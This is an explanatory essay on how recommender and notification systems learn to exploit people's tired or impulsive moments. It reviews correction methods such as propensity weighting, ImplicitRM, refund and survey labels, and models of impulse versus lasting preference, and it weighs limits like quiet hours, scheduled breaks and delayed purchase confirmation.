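*Doubly robust* estimation combines the weights with a model that predicts rewards. It takes the model's prediction for the new policy, then uses the weighted records only to correct the model's mistakes:

predicted reward under the new policy + weight × (recorded reward − predicted reward for the recorded action)

averaged over the log. Dudík and colleagues show that the result is unbiased if either the predictions or the propensities are right.

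Suppose a model predicts that B will sell 90 per 1,000 in vulnerable hours and 25 in calm ones, when the true figures are 100 and 20. For an even schedule, it predicts 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 25 = 38 sales. The log has 6 more vulnerable-hour sales than the model expected and 2 fewer calm-hour sales, so the corrected estimate is

38 + 6 × 1/3 − 2 × 2 = 36

If the engineers again use the wrong weight of 1/2 for vulnerable hours, this method gives 37, while weighting alone gives 46. Its estimate also varies less, because the large weights multiply only the prediction errors. But the method estimates recorded sales, so even a perfect version would put B's sales to vulnerable customers at 100 per 1,000.

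Weights may also have little effect on large neural networks, because a network that can fit every example doesn't have to favor some over others. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that the weights' influence faded as training went on, and suggested that it may last only if engineers stop training early. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same fading on a set of small images, but the weights still had an effect when training also penalized large parameters.

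The 2018 work suggests dropping records at random as an alternative. In the headphones log, engineers could keep a random sixth of B's vulnerable-hour messages and all of its calm-hour ones. That leaves 100 vulnerable-hour and 400 calm-hour messages, which is the right balance and gives an expected sales rate of 36 per 1,000, but it discards half of B's messages.

### ImplicitRM

Chatbot logs have a further gap. A user who doesn't copy a reply may have disliked it, or may have liked it and had no use for a copy. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, designed ImplicitRM for this problem. It treats feedback as a product:

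copy = preference × act

where preference is 1 if the user likes the reply, and act is 1 if the user is in a position to give feedback. This divides replies into four groups:

| | User would give feedback | User wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| User likes the reply | Copied | Not copied |
| User dislikes the reply | Not copied | Not copied |

The log shows only whether the user copied the reply, so three of the groups look identical. ImplicitRM trains one small network to estimate the chance that a user likes a reply and another to estimate the chance that they would act. Both networks take a frozen language model's representation of the prompt and reply as input.

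Suppose the networks estimate a 60% chance of liking and a 50% chance of acting. The user then copies the reply 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time. If they don't, the chance that they liked it anyway is

0.6 × 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 43%

In training, a copied reply counts as fully liked, and this uncopied one counts as 43% liked and 57% disliked. The preference network adjusts its estimates to fit these labels, and the other network does the same for the chance of acting. The system then recalculates the groups and repeats the process.

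The proof of unbiasedness relies on averaging the labels. A reply like this one gets a label of 1 in 30% of cases and 0.43 in the other 70%, so its average label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.43 ≈ 0.6, which is the true chance of liking. The expected training loss is therefore the same as if the engineers had known every preference.

The proof assumes that the group probabilities are correct and that, for a given prompt and reply, liking the reply doesn't affect whether someone acts. The first assumption is hard to satisfy because copies alone can't separate the chance of liking a reply from the chance of acting. A 30% copying rate could mean that 60% of people like the reply and half of them act, or that 30% like it and all of them act. Telling these cases apart requires something other than the copies, such as how the networks generalize from one kind of reply to another.

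Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets of rated replies. They turned the ratings into likes and dislikes, simulated which replies users would copy, and hid the rest of the labels. On the UltraFeedback dataset, a model that treated every uncopied reply as disliked explained 15% of the variation in the true labels. The best of the 14 other methods explained 48%, and ImplicitRM explained 52%. Its advantage over the simple model was largest when users copied few of the replies they liked.

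The team also used the reward models to train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. Its safety score against attempts to get around its safeguards was 0.93 with ImplicitRM, compared with 0.84 with the simple reward model. However, the feedback was simulated, and whether simulated users acted depended on whether they liked the reply. The proof assumes no such dependence, so the experiments don't test the theory under the conditions it requires.

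The main problem for exploitative timing is that ImplicitRM counts every copy as a real preference. If purchases replace copies, all 100 of B's vulnerable-hour sales get the label 1, although customers regret 80 of them. ImplicitRM can count some people who didn't buy the headphones as people who would have liked them, but it can't count any buyer as someone who didn't want them. Its estimate of the share of people who like the headphones therefore can't be lower than the purchase rate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and suggest that later work could deal with accidental clicks.

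### Correcting for false positives

A method from 2024 does allow for purchases that people didn't want. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, combine propensity weighting with a correction for wrong labels. If everyone who wants the product buys it, the correction amounts to

share who want it = (share who buy − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate)

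where the false-positive rate is the share of people who buy among those who don't want the product. The full method also allows for people who want something and don't buy it. Li and colleagues estimate the error rates from the extremes of the data, assuming that at least one case is certainly positive and another certainly negative.

They also assume that error rates are the same everywhere, but exploitative timing makes them higher in vulnerable hours. In those hours, 980 of every 1,000 people wouldn't endorse buying from offer B, but 80 of them (8.2%) buy anyway. In calm hours the rate is 0.2%. If engineers apply the overall average of 1.8% to both, the formula gives 84 wanted purchases per 1,000 messages in vulnerable hours and 2 in calm hours. The true figures are 20 and 18, so the correction makes vulnerable hours look even better relative to calm hours than the raw sales did. Using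 separate rates for each kind of hour would fix this, but to estimate them the company has to know which purchases people regretted.

### New labels from returns

If the company could label every purchase by whether the customer still approved of it later, offer A would score higher than B at every hour. Training would then not reward the model for sending B to tired people, even if its inputs showed who was tired. The company would still need a way to get those labels.

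Some shopping platforms already use refunds to decide which purchases count as conversions. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Entire Space Cascade Delayed Feedback Modeling for Effective Conversion Rate Prediction*, define an effective conversion as a purchase with no later refund. They train a model on all clicks to predict the chance of a purchase followed by a refund, because refund records are sparse and exist only for people who bought something.

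Luo, Xv and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, built a similar system with ad data from Taobao, the Chinese shopping app. It estimates

chance of a kept purchase = chance of purchase × (1 − chance of refund)

Predicting purchases and refunds separately worked better than predicting kept purchases directly. The direct version overestimated kept purchases by 24%, compared with 4% for the separate version. Luo and colleagues think this is because the direct version can't distinguish a refunded purchase from a click that led to nothing.

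A refund can arrive weeks after the sale, but a recommender needs fresh data. Luo and colleagues wait 15 minutes after a purchase and then provisionally count it as kept. If a refund comes later, they add a new record to the training data. These extra records distort the proportions, so the system also weights each example by the estimated chance that its label will arrive late. With these corrections, the model achieved 81% of the ranking improvement that immediate, complete labels would have brought.

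Delay is therefore manageable for quick refunds. But the main experiments counted a refund only if it came within three days of the purchase, and someone who waits two days for headphones to arrive may not regret buying them until the following week. On Taobao, people who clicked between midnight and 4 a.m. were much less likely to buy, and less likely to buy and keep the product. Luo and colleagues use this pattern to argue for continuous retraining and don't examine whether night-time buyers asked for more refunds.

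People who never return anything are a bigger problem than late refunds. In the headphones example, removing refunded sales changes the ranking only if customers return about 79% of what they regret. Engineers could instead scale the returns up. If a survey shows that people send back a fifth of the purchases they regret, each return counts as five regretted purchases. B's 100 vulnerable-hour sales lead to 16 returns, so the estimate is 100 − 16 × 5 = 20 endorsed purchases, which is correct and well below A's 36.

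The scaling fails if vulnerable people are less likely to return purchases they regret. If exhausted customers return only a tenth of these, B has 8 returns, the estimate is 100 − 8 × 5 = 60, and B seems better than A again. The engineers would need a separate return rate for exhausted people, who may also be the hardest to survey.

### New labels from surveys

*USM* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok uses short surveys in the video feed to ask people whether they liked a recent video or found it inappropriate. A model learns to predict the answers, and the recommender includes these predictions in each video's score.

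Few people answer, and those who do are not typical. A second model therefore predicts how likely each person is to answer, and the system weights each answer by one divided by that probability. If users of a certain kind answer one time in ten, each of their answers counts ten times. This is inverse propensity weighting again, applied to the user's decision to answer instead of the company's decision to show something.

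The weights helped most among the quarter of users least likely to answer the satisfaction survey, where the model's chance of ranking a disliked video above another one rose from 71% to 85.5%. In live tests, the share of survey answers in which users called a video inappropriate fell by 3.53%. Yu and colleagues warn that some people answer at random.

The weights also assume that people who answer feel much the same as similar people who don't. But someone may skip the question because they are ashamed of the purchase. In the headphones example, the survey would still rank A above B in vulnerable hours as long as buyers with regrets were at least about 40% as likely to answer as satisfied buyers.

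TikTok's questions come too soon to measure endorsed choice, since people answer them while still scrolling. To measure regret, a company would have to ask the next day or later, and would probably get fewer answers. It could then train a model on those answers to label the other purchases. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes this approach for a support chatbot, where most users never said whether it had solved their problem. Training on the filled-in answers gave better results on new data than training on the real answers alone. For purchases, though, the model would need some sign of the customer's state, or it would give a tired buyer and a rested buyer the same label.

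### Deleting suspect records

The simplest fix is to delete records that may come from vulnerable moments. If the engineers remove every vulnerable-hour message from the headphones log, A sells 40 per 1,000 messages in the remaining records and B sells 20. A model that doesn't have the hour as an input will then send A all day.

The company loses more than half of its data on offer B this way, including some purchases that people were glad they made. The approach also depends on recognizing the right records. Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from borderline conversations that their filter had missed. Similarly, a rule based on the time of day would miss people who are exhausted in the afternoon.

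Engineers sometimes use a model's predictions to choose which records to delete. Li and colleagues cite methods based on the finding that models tend to assign low probabilities to wrong labels early in training, so deleting the least probable records removes many errors. This works for stray clicks, but it could keep exploitative sales because they are predictable. A model with data on the customer's state gives a vulnerable-hour sale of B a 10% chance, compared with 4% for a sale of A and 2% for a calm-hour sale of B. The rule would therefore delete the calm-hour sales of B first, although customers endorse 90% of them.

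If engineers delete the purchases made in vulnerable hours but keep the ignored messages, instead of deleting both, the model will learn that nobody buys anything in those hours. A system that chooses when to send messages would then stop sending them in those hours, including offers that people would have been glad to receive.

If they delete whole records, the model has no data for those hours, but the system still has to act in them. A model fitted to B's rising evening sales may predict that they keep rising after midnight. Propensity weighting in effect gives missing situations a reward of zero, which is a low score if all the rewards are positive but a high one if they are mostly negative, as they might be if the company counted complaints or regretted purchases. In an example by Sachdeva and colleagues, where rewards run from −1 to 0, a learner with unlimited data may still choose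 a policy worth −0.7 over one worth −0.1, because the worse policy takes untried actions 60% of the time.

Sachdeva and colleagues consider three remedies for gaps in the log. The system can refuse to take any action that the log doesn't cover, but this may rule out the best one. It can fill the gaps with predicted rewards, but this works only as well as the predictions. Or engineers can restrict training to policies that rarely take actions the log doesn't cover, which the researchers found particularly effective. Under this third remedy, an app that has deleted its midnight records would send very little at midnight.

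## Can a model of the user separate impulse from lasting preference?

Most people never say which choices they regret, so some researchers try to infer it. They assume that choice has a certain structure, such as an impulsive part and a deliberate part, and use it to infer from behavior logs what people want in the longer run. The answers depend heavily on the assumed structure, because the same behavior fits many different accounts of what a person wants.

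### An impulsive part and a deliberate part

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a person who goes through a feed one item at a time. If an item appeals to the person's impulsive part, they continue to the next one automatically. Otherwise, the deliberate part decides whether to stay or leave. It also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account that the impulsive part may prolong the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate part's preferences as what the person actually wants.

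Four numbers describe the feed and its user:

- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive part. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *moreishness*, as with potato chips.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate part still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item that the deliberate part still wants.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.

At first the person wants to be there, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that they have had enough, but the impulsive part keeps them for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs them W. So

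items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose a woman watches short videos, with v = 1.5 and W = 1:

| Feed | p | Videos she wants | Videos she watches | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| More of what she wants | 0 | 14 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.83 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
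| More moreish still | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that records only the length of visits can't tell whether it has improved the feed or made it more moreish (harder to stop watching), since a user might watch 14 videos in either case. If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish, her visits get longer until they are worth nothing to her, and then she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the feed with the most engagement always leaves the user with a net value of zero.

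Moreish content can be good for users. If the more moreish videos are also more enjoyable, engagement and value rise together up to a point. Engagement can also be a misleading measure of value when nobody acts on impulse, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough. Maximizing engagement works well if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value.

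In the model, moreishness is a property of the content, but it could also depend on the viewer's state. Suppose the same feed has p = 0.5 when the woman is rested and 0.8 when she is tired. When she is tired, her average visit grows from 11 videos to 14, while its value to her falls from 4 to 1. A notification system that learns from the length of visits would learn to notify her when she is tired.

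A notification may also weaken the deliberate part's control over whether to visit the platform, the only decision the model assigns entirely to it. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss videos embedded in other sites, which people come across without deciding to visit the platform. If a midnight notification works in a similar way, the woman can no longer protect herself by staying away. With p = 0.9, she would watch 19 videos, at a net value of −4.

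*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user as having a deliberate part, which decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and an impulsive part, which decides for how long. The paper studies how much foresight a user needs to steer the algorithm toward their own interests. Exhausted people probably have less foresight, so they may be least able to correct a system just when it is learning from them.

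### Inferring value from return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, in *System-2 Recommenders*, infer value from whether people come back later, rather than from what they do during a visit. They assume that a visit that merely left someone wanting more raises their chance of returning only briefly, while a valuable visit raises it for longer.

They use a *Hawkes process*, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Here the events are visits:

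visit rate = μ + sum over past visits of (a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

where μ is the person's base rate and s is the time since the past visit. The numbers a₁ and a₂ are the extra visits that the past visit directly brings about, through its moreishness and its value respectively. They depend on what the person saw. The numbers β₁ and β₂ set how fast the two effects fade, and the model requires the first to fade faster.

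Suppose time is measured in days, with β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. A moreish visit has a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and a valuable one has a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4. Immediately afterwards, the moreish visit adds 1.7 visits a day to the rate, while the valuable one adds only 0.8. Two days later, the valuable visit adds about four times as much as the moreish one. A system that looked only at the next few hours would wrongly rank the moreish visit higher.

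Agarwal and colleagues prove that with enough data this method recovers both sets of preferences. The theorem assumes that the two effects fade at different rates, that the items people see vary enough to reveal every dimension of their tastes, and that what the platform shows at a given time doesn't depend on when the person visited before. Notification systems violate the last condition. LinkedIn's, for example, uses the time of the last visit to decide whether to send a message, so the theorem doesn't apply to its logs.

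The experiments used only data simulated from the same model, so they test whether the method can recover the model's parameters, not whether people behave as the model assumes. When the two effects faded at the same rate, the errors in the estimated preferences were very large. The errors shrank as the rates moved apart and leveled off when the moreish effect faded four times as fast. That experiment used about a million visits by a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many, but Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike.

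They also compared recommendations based on estimated value alone with recommendations based on value and moreishness combined, which stood in for engagement. Recommendations based on value alone reached the highest value possible in the simulation, while the combined approach reached little more than half of that when moreishness conflicted even slightly with value.

### Do people come back only for what they value?

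Habit brings people back too, and it can last much longer than a day or two. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that recorded their screen time. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%.

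After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. So using these apps makes people use them more for weeks afterwards. In the return-visit model, an effect this slow would count as value.

Some habitual use may reflect what the user values. Allcott and colleagues point out that a habit can reflect learning or investment, such as getting to know the people in an online group. But a gambler can return to a betting site every week for years and wish they didn't. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive behavior, so their method is least suitable where exploitative timing could do the most harm.

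They reply that earlier research found a positive correlation between value and long-term retention, and they expect return visits to track value on average. This is plausible for clickbait, which people may tire of quickly. However, LinkedIn and Douyin already reward their notification systems for return visits, without separating the fast effect of a message from the slow one. A company could claim to use the return-visit method while only training its system to bring people back.

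Daily routines cause another problem. If someone opens an app at 11 every night, each visit seems to cause the next day's. Agarwal and colleagues suggest letting the base rate μ vary over time, which would account for the routine but wouldn't show whether the person is glad to have it. Return visits are also a poor measure of satisfaction with occasional purchases, because a buyer who loves their new headphones has no reason to buy another pair but may return to the shop for a refund if they regret them.

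### Temptation and enrichment

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, rely on the difference between what people choose and how they rate it afterwards. In their model, each item has an *enrichment* u, its real value to the person, and a *temptation* v, its immediate appeal. A person chooses the option with the highest

choice score = c × u + (1 − c) × v

and then gives a rating based on

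feedback score = f × u + (1 − f) × v

The key assumption is that f is larger than c, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it.

Suppose c = 0.25 and f = 0.75. A documentary has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, while a gossip video has 3 and 9. The gossip video has the higher choice score, 7.5 to 3.5, but the documentary gets the better rating, 6.5 to 4.5. A platform that knew c and f could calculate each video's enrichment and temptation from its two scores. In practice, it has to estimate c, f, and the videos' enrichment and temptation together, using data from many users.

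The model also includes what the person would do if they turned down the recommendation, so recommending the most enriching item can be a mistake. If the alternative is online gambling, an informational video about language models may be too dull to keep the person away from it, and a popular science show would do more good. If the alternative is studying for an exam, the dull video is the better recommendation because the student will soon go back to work. Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment in each round, counting the chance that the person does something else. By the same logic, sending nothing at midnight isn't always the kindest option, since that depends on what the person would otherwise be doing.

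In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this strategy beat recommenders based on clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. The team also used the MovieLens dataset, which has 32 million film ratings but no record of which recommended films people passed over. They therefore simulated the clicks and assumed that temptation had no effect on ratings. They then treated the fitted model as the truth and tested the strategy on choices simulated from it. The strategy beat the others again, but the simulated choices were generated under the same assumptions that the strategy relies on.

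The weights c and f are fixed for each person, but exploitative timing works by changing them. Fatigue might lower c, so that temptation counts for more in the choice. It might also lower f if the person gives the rating before going to bed. If the two weights became equal, the choice and feedback scores would be identical, and the ratings would add no information. A rating given the next afternoon would be safer.

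### Why behavior alone can't settle it

All these methods add an assumption about which behavior reflects what people really want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person as a pair, (planner, reward), and an observer sees only the person's actions. The reward is what the person wants, and the planner is whatever turns those wants into actions, including every bias and mistake.

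The theorem states that for any behavior and any reward, some planner produces that behavior from that reward. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed behavior no matter what the person wants. The behavior therefore rules out no reward. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, which is far more than any log contains.

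Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and show that this doesn't help. Any pair that fits must reproduce the behavior, so its description can't be much shorter than a description of the behavior itself. Some absurd pairs are hardly any longer than that:

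- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always gets it wrong.

The explanation in which people never make mistakes is close to what engineers assume when they train a reward model on purchases alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is longer than these absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Another of their results doesn't depend on this conjecture. In any sensible account, reversing everything the person wants, and also reversing the planner so that it pursues the opposite of its goals, gives the same behavior with a description about as long. Simplicity therefore can't separate a person's preferences from their exact opposite. These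 results assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible account is the shortest.

Nobody seriously believes that their neighbor wants the opposite of everything the neighbor does. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what others want and what mistakes they make. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that a learning system needs some too.

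The problem is easy to see in the headphones example. The woman buys the headphones for $80 at midnight but wouldn't buy them at noon. Two explanations fit:

| Explanation | Worth to her at noon | Worth to her at midnight | Her error at midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | $60 | $60 | Overvalues them by $40 |
| Night-time taste | $60 | $100 | None |

Both explanations predict that, at any price between $60 and $100, she will buy the headphones at midnight but not at noon. Varying the price every day for ten years wouldn't show which is right. Neither explanation is simpler, since each consists of a value of $60 and a midnight change of $40. A third possible explanation is that the headphones are always worth $100 to her and she is too cautious at noon.

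The choice between these two explanations matters a great deal for training. The midnight sale costs her $20 if she is making a mistake, but she gains $20 if she has a night-time taste, and then midnight is the right time to send the offer. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar ambiguity in manipulative advertising. A system that shows people such ads may infer from the sales that they like the products, when the ads have overridden what they want.

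It is hard to believe that a user who orders headphones at night, for delivery in two days, does so because they like headphones more at night. But that judgment depends on knowing how people use headphones, which can't be inferred from the purchase log. If the user had chosen a playlist of sleep music, a night-time taste would be the more natural explanation.

### Asking people

The obvious way to decide between the two explanations is to ask the woman, but the question needs care. If the app asks at noon what the headphones are worth to her, she may say $60 under either explanation. A more useful question is whether she wants her midnight purchases to influence what the app offers her. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that behavioral data can't reveal such preferences about one's own preferences, and that a recommender could hardly serve them without asking.

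Some evidence supports asking people what they prefer. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) studied a MovieLens feature that asks people to predict how they will rate a film they haven't seen. Their predictions were more accurate than the recommender's. But the paper also cites earlier findings that people rate the same item differently on different occasions, and that seeing a predicted rating pulls their own rating toward it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of the questions can change what people say about their values. So people's answers can separate impulse from lasting preference only if the company assumes that answers given under certain conditions deserve more weight than purchases.

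Earlier methods used survey answers to relabel individual records. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a few answers to find out what kind of content a platform has. If satisfaction rises and then falls as visits get longer, the content is probably valuable but also moreish. Asking people how much they had wanted to watch gives a more direct measure. If the woman wanted ten videos and watched 14, the four extra videos imply that p = 0.8.

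A platform can get similar evidence by inserting a suggested break into the feed. People who still want to watch will carry on, while those watching only on impulse get a chance to leave. If many more people leave at a 1 a.m. break than at a 1 p.m. break, that suggests impulsive late-night viewing, although some of them will just be going to bed.

### Limits people set on themselves

A limit someone sets in advance shows what they wanted before the temptation arrived, and Bernheim and Rangel also give weight to such commitments. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, a second randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override a limit immediately. Nobody paid them to use the feature, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Use of the six apps fell by 22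 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

Allcott and colleagues estimate from these results that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, which in their data includes YouTube and web browsing. In the first three weeks, limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day, and the researchers assume that this removed the whole self-control problem. They then add the effect of habit, which they measured with the payments. Their figures imply that an extra minute of daily use over three weeks adds about 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three after that, and about 0.49 in total. Over the long run, people without self-control problems would therefore use the apps less by

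24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

out of an average of 153.

The experiment provides solid evidence that the limits reduced use, but the 31% figure depends on the model. The model predicted that the effect of the limits would grow as old habits faded, but the effect shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. Their other estimation methods mostly gave figures higher than 31%. The participants had volunteered through ads on Facebook and Instagram, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their ideal use, so simply offering the feature would probably have reduced use less.

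Participants also vary widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The brief cautions that the data predate much of the growth in short videos. It also stresses that people can still get a lot out of an app they use more than they would like.

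The estimate's main drawback for a company correcting its logs is that it doesn't identify which minutes were unwanted. Cutting the weight of every record by 31% would leave the ranking of noon and midnight unchanged. The limits were daily totals, so they don't show whether people mainly wanted to cut late-night use. Limits on particular hours would be more informative. If the woman blocks shopping apps after 11 p.m., a mistake becomes a much more likely explanation than a night-time taste.

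If a user sets no limit, the company learns very little. Only 5% of participants were using an app to limit their phone use before the experiment, yet most used limits once they had a convenient tool and some guidance. People may also fail to see how large the problem is. Participants who received neither treatment repeatedly underestimated their future use of the apps by about six minutes a day.

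### Stating which moments count

A company can also settle ambiguous cases with an explicit rule. It might treat a midnight purchase as evidence of preference only if the same customer tends to choose similar products at noon. Under this rule, the headphone sale doesn't count. The company is deciding how to treat the woman's purchase even though nobody knows whether it was a mistake. If the company publishes the rule, customers or regulators can object to it.

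The models of choice also contain such rules, though less visibly. Kleinberg and colleagues favor the deliberate part of the user, Agarwal and colleagues favor whatever has a slow effect on visits, and Anwar and colleagues favor whatever counts for more in ratings than in choices. Someone who agrees with Sugden that the tired self is as much the person as the rested one could reject all three.

No single rule suits every product. The noon test is reasonable for headphones, which the woman will use at all hours, but it would discard most of the useful records for sleep music, because people have little reason to choose sleep music at noon.

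## Which limits on timing and on training data help?

A company can restrict what its system does without first working out which purchases people regret. These limits help most when they stop the model from choosing when to send messages, or when they let the customer reconsider later. Most of the relevant laws restrict messages or designs but don't stop the company from training its next model on the sales those messages produced.

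### Quiet hours and caps

Quiet hours block messages at set times, such as 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. How much they help depends on what the system controls. In the headphones example, customers are vulnerable during 20% of the hours when the app could message them. Suppose quiet hours remove three quarters of the vulnerable hours and none of the calm ones. If the app spreads its messages evenly and the model only picks the offer, 5 of every 85 remaining hours, or about 6%, are vulnerable ones, and net endorsed sales per 1,000 messages rise from 13.6 to 26.6.

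If the model also picks the hour, and each customer has one vulnerable hour left in the day, it sends the high-pressure offer then and the result stays at −60. A system that can't send at 11:40 p.m. may switch to 10:55 p.m. or Friday afternoon. Quiet hours also don't help when the woman opens the app herself at midnight and sees the countdown clock.

Limits on night-time messages keep new ones out of the log, but the old records remain. Most people would get their messages a few hours late. A night-shift nurse, however, may miss an offer that expires while she sleeps during the day. Fraud alerts need an exemption.

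A cap on the number of messages can fail to reduce the number sent when customers are vulnerable. Suppose the day has five equal slots, and each customer is vulnerable during one of them. An app that sends one message per slot reaches each customer once while they are vulnerable. Under a cap of one message a day, a system that maximizes sales sends that message in the vulnerable slot, so the cap removes 80% of the messages but none of those sent when customers are vulnerable.

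Choosing the slot at random would also cut the messages sent when people are vulnerable by 80%. The app may lose few clicks, since personal timing brought Kuaishou only slightly more than even spacing did. Some people would get messages at inconvenient times, so the app could let them choose their own hours in advance.

### Hiding the hour and the person's state

Engineers who hide the hour from a model also have to look for other inputs that reveal it. If the inputs include the time of someone's last visit, 11:10 p.m., and the 30 minutes that have passed since, the model can calculate that it is 11:40. Training a second model to predict the hour from the remaining inputs would expose such leaks.

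Hiding signs of distress has a more serious drawback. A chatbot that can't detect a user's desperation won't use it to push a loan, but it also won't suggest a helpline. A better rule would let the support feature use those signs but withhold them from the models that sell things. Those models could still learn to use other data that correlates with distress.

### Scheduled breaks

Many platforms let people set reminders to take a break. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, let an algorithm choose how often to suggest one. They borrow equations that ecologists use for predators and prey, with use of the platform as the predator and the person's interest as the prey:

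change in use = use × (β × interest × (1 − p) − α)

change in interest = interest × (γ × (1 − interest) − δ × use × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of requests that the system answers with a break instead of a recommendation. Recommendations draw the person back with strength β, and use fades by itself at rate α. Interest recovers at rate γ, and use wears it down at rate δ. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that long-run use is highest when

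p = 1 − 2α/β

or when p = 0, if that formula gives a negative number. The best schedule therefore depends on how strongly the recommendations attract the person:

| β ÷ α | Best share of breaks | Gain in long-run use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 20% | 4% |
| 4 | 50% | 33% |

In tests on simulated behavior based on real film ratings, the method raised long-term use by 5.98% compared with no breaks. Long-term use was also 5.74% higher than with a "safety switch", which suggests a break once use passes a fixed threshold, even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight. A slightly lower threshold reduced use.

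A company would have a commercial reason to adopt such a schedule, which is true of few of these measures. But the schedule maximizes use, and Saig and Rosenfeld assume that long-term use and well-being go together. A break that brings people back more often harms those who wish they could quit. Saig and Rosenfeld also appeal to the shaky theory of ego depletion, although their mathematics doesn't depend on it.

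The schedule sets only how often breaks come. If engineers let it set their timing too, it might learn to suggest breaks when people are rested and about to leave anyway. A fixed break at 1 a.m. would avoid that, but it would interrupt people who are happily watching a film, though anyone could dismiss the break.

### A second model that discourages long sessions

*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender with two parts. One gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. The other gains a point when the user avoids content and loses one when the user stays too long.

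Each simulated user had a habitual part and a planning part. Brief use had a 50% chance of turning into prolonged use, which could lead to harmful aftereffects. For each type of user, the researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps and classified behavior by whether the user kept choosing short-term rewards over the best long-term plan.

When the recommender only maximized engagement, most users who found the content highly addictive developed addiction-like behavior. Adding the second part reduced this, but over time many users left the platform. The balance was more stable when the engagement part learned slowly. It was better still when both parts learned from every interaction, and Livella and colleagues report that this version reduced addiction-like behavior without sacrificing engagement. It also worked with 16 kinds of content instead of four.

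The result is encouraging, but the researchers decided which simulated sessions did harm. A real platform can measure the length of a session but not whether the person will regret it, so the second part would also discourage a long video call or an evening of lectures, and it would miss a midnight purchase that takes 30 seconds. The engagement part could also learn to replace one long session with many short ones, unless the penalty covers total use.

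### Purchases that wait until morning

A shop could hold every late-night order until the customer confirms it the next day. This prevents some regretted purchases. Unlike most limits on sending, it also improves the training data, because the shop can log the confirmation as the sale.

In vulnerable hours, customers endorse 20 of offer B's 100 sales and 36 of offer A's 40. If everyone who endorses a purchase confirms it, A gets more confirmations than B as long as fewer than 21% of buyers who regret their purchase confirm it. If a quarter of satisfied buyers forget to confirm, that limit falls to about 16%.

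A system that chooses when to ask for confirmation could get around the measure by asking at midnight again, so the shop should set a fixed time or let the customer choose one. The delay would be unacceptable for a taxi or urgent medicine, and it would make people miss cheap flights that sell out overnight.

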